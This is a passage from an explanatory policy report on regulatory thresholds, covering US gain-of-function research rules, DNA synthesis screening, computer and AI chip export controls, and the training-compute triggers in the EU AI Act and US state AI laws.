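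The 2026 policy repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word, but now uses it to explain when research "has the potential" for a listed result. It does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates research that needs a review from research that is banned. If a university puts the chance of a listed result at one in ten, the risk is surely non-trivial, so the project needs a review, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is substantial. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises institutions to develop defensible procedures for distinguishing non-trivial risk from substantial risk.

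A likelihood test also doesn't account for how bad the result would be. A one-in-a-hundred chance may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a treatable infection, but not if it is a pandemic. In both policies, severity is a separate condition, so a very severe outcome doesn't lower the probability needed to trigger a review.

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist leading a project must first state in writing whether it meets either definition, and a university official certifies the application. The funding agency then checks the statement, and the independent body reviews doubtful projects, normally within 90 days. Because scientists know most about their own experiments but also want the grant, the policy lets the independent body audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative statements each year. These audits could reveal how many risky projects the system misses, and few designations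 include anything like them.

Before an experiment, the evidence consists mostly of earlier results with similar organisms. NIH relied on such evidence in 2016, when it considered a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH accepted that the planned work was not subject to the funding pause but added a tripwire that required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, that this was unexpected, and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth disputed the last point. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. A tripwire can limit the harm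 from a mistaken forecast, but only if the researchers measure the result and report it.

The 2026 policy applies the same idea to all federally funded life science. Researchers must keep reassessing their work, stop at once if it may meet the definition of dangerous research, and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to "recognize and report" an unexpected result can lose up to five years of funding. This penalty gives researchers a reason to watch for unexpected results, but some might avoid running tests that would reveal them.

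Even after an experiment, the evidence can be indirect. The ferret studies didn't prove that the altered viruses would spread among people, and no ethical experiment could. Transmission between ferrets is an indicator of that risk, and experts who had read the full results still disagreed about how much danger it implied.

### Ordinary virology and narrow lists

Many virologists complain that rules based on expected results also restrict routine work. The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Some researchers had only wanted to infect mice with MERS to test treatments, but this can involve changing which species a virus infects. In January 2023, when the advisory board was proposing broader rules, more than 150 virologists published a commentary defending gain-of-function research and warning that excessive restrictions would hold back work against future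 pandemics.

The 2024 policy explicitly excluded some research from its stricter category. A guide from Texas Tech University lists antiviral drug studies and basic work on the characteristics of viruses among the exclusions, provided they stay within certain limits. The 2026 policy includes a promise not to prohibit the development of essential medical products, but no comparable list.

The policy's definition of a biological agent extends to microbes that can harm any "other living organism", which on a literal reading includes viruses that attack only bacteria. Doctors hope to use these viruses against infections that antibiotics can't cure, and researchers sometimes alter which bacteria the viruses attack. That counts as changing the "host range", one of the seven results. Only the condition about serious consequences for society keeps this work outside the policy, and each researcher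 has to judge whether that condition applies. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Other experts think the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

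People who want broader rules reply that the narrow ones missed dangerous work. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, a policy article written during a government review in 2022, found "substantial gaps" in the 2012 and 2017 policies. By then the health department's committee had reviewed only three projects under the 2017 framework, which could mean that dangerous experiments are rare or that funding officials seldom recognised them. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of gain-of-function work, welcomes the 2026 policy because he thinks lists can't cover everything biologists might do. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the policy's seven results come from the 2004 report and that the policy would bar the ferret experiments.

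His argument supports wide review better than a wide ban, because a mistaken flag can now cost a laboratory its grant.

### Screening orders for DNA

Governments have relied on lists for longer in regulating custom-made DNA, which biologists can buy from commercial suppliers. These suppliers began to develop safeguards after researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The suppliers' software compares each order with known genetic sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that under the US framework of 2024, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match belonged to a regulated organism or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. The exception matters because dangerous and innocuous organisms share many harmless genes. A revision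 in September 2024 also exempted sequences that matched the list but posed no known risk (OSTP, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2024).

The opposite mistake is to miss a harmful sequence that looks unfamiliar. In October 2025 *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, and some of the new versions got past the screening software. Drug makers did something similar with designer precursors. The researchers ran their tests only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. They could do this quickly because they only had to update software, whereas listing a new chemical requires a government to change the law.

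American officials had already planned to look beyond resemblance. In guidance for suppliers, the US health department (HHS, 2023) wanted screening to expand to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as the science improved. The 2024 framework set 13 October 2026 as the date for a standard based on function, which requires someone to work out what each sequence does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance on how to apply the standard had not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

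On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will itself try to defeat the screening tools. This should make the tools more consistent. In an earlier NIST test by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences it should have flagged, and the remaining disagreements came partly from different definitions of a sequence of concern.

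The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't cover private buyers, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market-access requirements could still spread screening abroad without a treaty. Synthetic DNA isn't a strictly necessary precursor, however. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University's point that biologists have many other ways to alter an organism. She also worries about the machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it.

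## Computer exports: a performance limit that had to be rewritten

The IAEA has been able to keep the same uranium thresholds for decades, but computers improve too quickly for a fixed limit. In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell one abroad. By the late 1990s many personal computers were faster. The government kept raising the limit, replaced the unit of measurement in 2006, and has gone through a similar sequence with AI chips since 2022.

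### Seven increases in eight years

American officials worried that other governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, test missiles by simulation and break codes. They measured speed by composite theoretical performance, which exporters could calculate from a machine's design without testing it. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, faced the strictest limits short of a near-total ban. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the changes up to 2002. The White House (2006) announced the next limit in a new unit, the weighted teraflop (WT).

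| Announced | Limit above which exports needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
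| February 2006 | 0.75 WT |

*From 1996 the limits are those for countries such as China and Russia.*

Going from 195 to 190,000 in ten years means doubling roughly every year. Manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine, so computers improved faster than individual processors did. Officials based the August 2000 limit on a computer with eight processors and the January 2002 limit on one with 32.

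The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, repeatedly asked where these numbers came from. The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The study considered factors such as a computer's size, the number of units sold and how easily an owner could upgrade it. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no data to support its conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well inside the range that the study called uncontrollable. GAO also found that the restricted countries couldn't readily buy such machines from non-American suppliers, because Japan, Germany and the UK had similar controls.

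The 1996 change cut the number of computer export licences the government issued from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. But exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, and several computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

The government based later limits on what manufacturers were expected to sell. In August 2000 it expected a 26,000 MTOPS computer to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000. When it raised the limit to 190,000, it relied on the industry's prediction that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of the ten was making them by May 2002, and some of the others had no plans to. Computers at or below the new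 limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defence officials told the auditors that the government had chosen the number based on the market and on what it thought it could control.

A limit based on danger would have been hard to set. The first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and the F-22 fighter with a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A faster computer lets weapons designers solve the same problems sooner or in more detail, but no particular speed makes a weapon possible, as 25 kg of uranium-235 does. The government therefore based the limit on which computers it could still keep from other countries. It raised the limit as the technical baseline rose, whether or not the computers it released had become any less useful for weapons.

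### Why clusters got around the limit

A limit on each machine does not stop a buyer from linking many machines into a *cluster*. The cluster's software divides a problem among the machines and combines their results. By 1999, people had used readily available components to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that controlling individual machines was "ineffective". One of its photographs shows a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries.

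But the parts of a problem are seldom independent. In a simulated explosion, what happens in one region affects the regions next to it, so the computers have to exchange results after every step. If the links between them are slow, fast processors spend much of their time waiting. MTOPS did not account for these links or for how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory also told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand.

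Government departments disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine, and GAO complained that the new limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. The old limit could not stop a determined government from getting a lot of computing power, but it could make that power slower and harder to use.

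Buyers could also purchase a machine below the limit and add processors later. GAO asked agencies for evidence that countries of concern had done this in violation of the rules, but the agencies had none.

### A new unit in 2006

By 2000, government experts and the computer industry agreed that MTOPS was outdated. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and could be wrong by a factor of two. But Congress had written it into the 1998 defence authorisation act, which required the president to justify any change in the level at which exporters had to notify the government. The Commerce Secretary said in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would take a new law, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that some people defended MTOPS as a common standard that was better than none. The think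 tank CSIS wanted to abolish the controls.

The replacement came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, put it into American law with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, starts with how many trillion 64-bit calculations a computer can perform each second. (A 64-bit number has 64 binary digits, and longer numbers are more precise.) The formula then multiplies that figure by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors.

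With a limit of 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion calculations per second (0.75 / 0.9), while a computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion without one (0.75 / 0.3). BIS considered vector machines more useful for military work and easier to control, because manufacturers built them to order. The weights therefore made the rule less over-broad, although BIS called the 0.3 a "rough approximation".

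The new unit did not solve the problem of a rising baseline. BIS chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) that the president's explanation to Congress again fell short of what the law required. Governments soon agreed to raise this limit too, and the president reported the change to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

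Some old thresholds also remained in the regulations. While drafting the 2006 rule, BIS found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS threshold in a section on processing licences. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985. BIS kept that control and converted its threshold into the new unit.

In 2006, BIS stopped giving credit for calculations on short numbers, which MTOPS had counted, because they made cheap processors look up to twice as good at scientific work as they really were. This decision mattered more later, when AI developers wanted those same calculations because they can train a neural network with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The new formula was therefore a poor guide to AI hardware, even though it was the best one for identifying a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

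### The chips made to fit

BIS began counting short calculations again in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance of its citizens as the reasons. The rule is the most developed attempt to set a legal threshold for the hardware AI needs, though it was not meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable AI.

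A chip needed a licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than memory and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip offers several bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, to prevent arguments over test results.

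Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. Its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. The condition on links reflects the lesson of the 1990s. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a chip with slow links is less useful in a cluster, however fast it is alone. A separate rule covered certain items going into Chinese supercomputers.

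A chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so Nvidia could escape the rule by changing only one. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so Nvidia had to make sure buyers couldn't undo the change. In 2023 it slowed the links on the newer H100 to make the H800. The H800 had about three times the A100's processing score, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence, while the A100 needed one.

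| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | up to 2.0 TB/s | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | up to 2.0 TB/s | Licence needed from October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Licence needed from October 2023 |
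| H20 | about 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Licence needed; easier to obtain from January 2026 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links. It kept the processing score under the name *total processing performance* (TPP) and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the performance density measure, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, for the buyer to recombine.

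A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that the lower band was necessary because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI.

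Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below all of these thresholds. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% under 2,400. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9, just under 3.2. A chip with the same performance but an area smaller than 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence. BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could restore them to the H100's full 900 GB/s.

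### Why a slower chip was still worth buying

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing score but more memory bandwidth, so it reads data from memory faster. This trade-off is poor for training a model but can be good for running a finished one, because the model writes its answer one piece (a *token*) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte, or 8 bits. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads 70 gigabytes from memory. This takes about 17.5 milliseconds on the H20, which reads 4.0 terabytes per second, and about 21 milliseconds on the H100, which reads 3.35. The calculation requires roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so the calculation takes less than half a millisecond, and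 memory speed limits how fast the chip produces tokens. With a single user, the H20, which was legal to sell, is therefore about 20% faster than the banned H100.

The H20's advantage disappears as more people use the model at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. In this simplified example, the H20's processor reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at nearly 300. A large company with steady traffic would still prefer the H100. But developers now also run models at length during training, to generate practice answers and grade them, so a chip that runs models well also helps build them.

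BIS deliberately left memory out of its 2022 test. In December 2024 it restricted exports of fast memory, but not of processors that already contained it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, would need a licence for China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It had designed the H20 to stay within a published threshold, which is supposed to let companies know in advance what they may sell.

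### From a fixed limit to last year's chip

In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In July it said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

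In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse license applications for such chips. It now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both. Exporters must also have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and a product's sales to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers.

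The 4,800 line still determines whether a chip needs a licence, but the new line, more than four times higher, determines whether BIS is likely to grant one. As with MTOPS, officials relaxed the treatment of a product after the industry had moved on to a better one. But in the 1990s the government said it had no choice because ordinary computers had passed the limit. The H200 was not an ordinary computer, and China could not easily get an equivalent elsewhere. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, a commercial and diplomatic judgement that no measurement of the chip could settle.

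### Did the limits fail?

Much of the evidence suggests that they did. Nvidia produced a compliant chip within weeks of the first rule and another soon after the second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. After the regulator published its measure, Nvidia optimised the aspects of performance that the measure left out, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

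But the limits did make the chips Nvidia designed to meet them less useful. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or about 15%, to manage communication, partly because the chip's links were slower. Some of those units would have been needed even with faster links. The H20 lost more processing power. A developer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak processing of one H100, and together they draw almost four times as much electricity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

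The total delay is hard to estimate because Chinese companies also stockpiled chips, rented them abroad and bought smuggled ones. The difference between the two compliant designs still matters for drafting a threshold. Slow links were a weak restriction on training because good software could make up for much of the loss. Software can't compensate as easily for a shortage of raw processing power, so the 2023 limit probably slowed training more than the 2022 one, even though it allowed a chip that was very good for running models to stay on sale for another 18 months.

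## Training compute as the trigger in AI law

Export controls limit how fast a chip can calculate, whereas laws on AI models are mostly based on the total number of operations used to train a model, whatever the chips. The European Union, California and New York all use this total to decide which developers have extra duties, as did a US executive order until January 2025.

A legislature that wants to act before a model exists has few measures to choose from besides training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call it the most suitable metric currently available for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission,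 add that compute costs money, so a high threshold directs regulation at the richest developers.

Meta, for example, reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU hours to train the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $62 million. At the same efficiency, 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million and 10^26 about $160 million. A threshold in this range excludes nearly all universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

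### How developers count it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training software works out how to improve the model. The formula assumes a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

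Two of Meta's models fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above it.

The Austrian regulator RTR has the same figure for the larger model, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

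Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds each one runs, its peak speed, and the share of that speed it achieves on average. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

An outsider who uses both methods can get estimates on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Meta reported 7.0 million H100 hours for its 70-billion-parameter model. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and the Commission's examples assume that chips achieve half their peak speed. This gives about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the formula's result and above the threshold. Meta's chips probably ran at less than half their peak speed, or some of the hours went to work the formula leaves out. Meta can check its records, but a regulator would have to ask for them. Erben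 and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report both estimates, so that officials can investigate large gaps.

Deciding which operations count is also hard. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains it on the best ten. The model generates about ten tokens for every one the developer keeps, at about two operations per parameter each. Each kept token therefore takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, or 26 in total. A developer who counted only the training operations would report less than a quarter of the true amount.

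The guidelines leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that grade answers. They also leave out the compute behind a parent model in *distillation*, where a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

### The laws and the bill

| Measure | Status | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
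| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar to California's |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the government |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed in September 2025 | 10^26 | Handing the model over for federal evaluation before deployment |

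In the EU, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it qualifies. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, so the notice can come before the model exists.

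A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts. It can't rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses a risk that somebody must manage. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, capabilities and the number of users. The AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

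California's SB 53 has no such second route. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers into two tiers. All covered developers must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company with billions in investment but no product to sell would therefore be in the lighter tier, even if it trained the largest model in the world.

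An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but changing them would require a new law. Congress's experience with MTOPS, the computer speed measure it wrote into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, suggests that this could be slow.

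In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill with the same 10^26 threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53. Its lighter duties make a crude threshold easier to tolerate, but his objection about smaller models still applies.

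New York's RAISE Act originally used training cost as well as compute. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's approach, with 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft federal law that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could include both of these. The draft also uses $500 million in revenue to define a large developer.

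President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure. It required developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, and it let the Commerce Department update the technical conditions. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, evidently because the drafters saw that a narrow model could be dangerous with much less compute than a general one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reporting.

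The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Developers would have to give the Energy Department whatever it requested for its evaluation programme, including code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters). Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

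The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but faults it for not requiring disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. This omission wastes one of the main advantages of using compute as a trigger, which is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The bill would let them wait to disclose until the model was ready for customers.

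### How well compute tracks danger

The evidence that training compute indicates a model's ability is strongest for a very general skill, predicting the next token in a text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at this. The link is weaker for scores averaged over many tasks, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons needs to know how well a model performs particular tasks, which is what compute predicts least well.

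The link has also weakened as developers have changed how they train. They used to spend nearly all their compute on *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, but now spend more on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards good answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. If so, a regulator ranking the two by compute would have placed GPT-4.5 higher, though it was weaker at reasoning. Epoch attributed the drop in compute to the high returns OpenAI was getting from later stages of training. It didn't expect the decline to last, because developers would eventually need larger training runs again.

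In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and claimed that it performed about as well as its earlier 405-billion-parameter model. Meta credited better methods in the later stages of training. By the formula, Llama 3.3 used about a sixth of the larger model's compute and was below the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek's R1 was a more serious miss. The Chinese company released it in January 2025, and it reportedly came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went on later training, which would make the total roughly 4.1 × 10^24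 FLOP. This is less than half the EU's threshold and about 4% of California's. The Commission could have designated such a model under the AI Act, but California would have had no power over it.

Distillation can reduce training compute much further. Suppose a developer has Meta's 405-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22. The total is about 8.6 × 10^23, or about 2% of the compute Meta used to train the original. The small model would not learn everything the large one can do, but it could learn a good deal that would take more compute to learn from ordinary text.

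The Commission left out the parent model's compute because counting all 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have put every small model distilled from Meta's over the threshold, including many that could run on a laptop. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a distilled model if its parent was above the compute threshold and the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute.

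Later modifications create a similar gap. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore modify that model using more compute than the threshold at which the EU presumes a new model poses systemic risk, and still not count as a provider.

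None of these thresholds includes the compute people use when they run a finished model. Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can have them try a problem many times. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 1.4 × 10^17 to write a million. A user can use a thousand times as much compute on a hard problem, and may get a much better answer, without adding to the training total. Regulators could hardly include this compute in a threshold that applies before training, because nobody knows at that point how users will run the model.

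### What a threshold means three years later

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold each year, then after three years a developer needs only 1/27 of the compute. A model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^23. A threshold left at 10^25 FLOP would then cover only models at least as capable as those that originally took 2.7 × 10^26.

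Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. Small differences in the annual rate become large after three years:

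| Assumption | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute that would then match 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8× | 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8× | 23× | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Threefold | 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Amodei | 4× | 64× | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3× | 147× | 6.8 × 10^22 |

Algorithmic progress may not proceed at the same rate for models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the historical gain came from a few changes that help large models far more than small ones. If so, better algorithms have improved small models more slowly than the averages suggest, although distillation can still help them.

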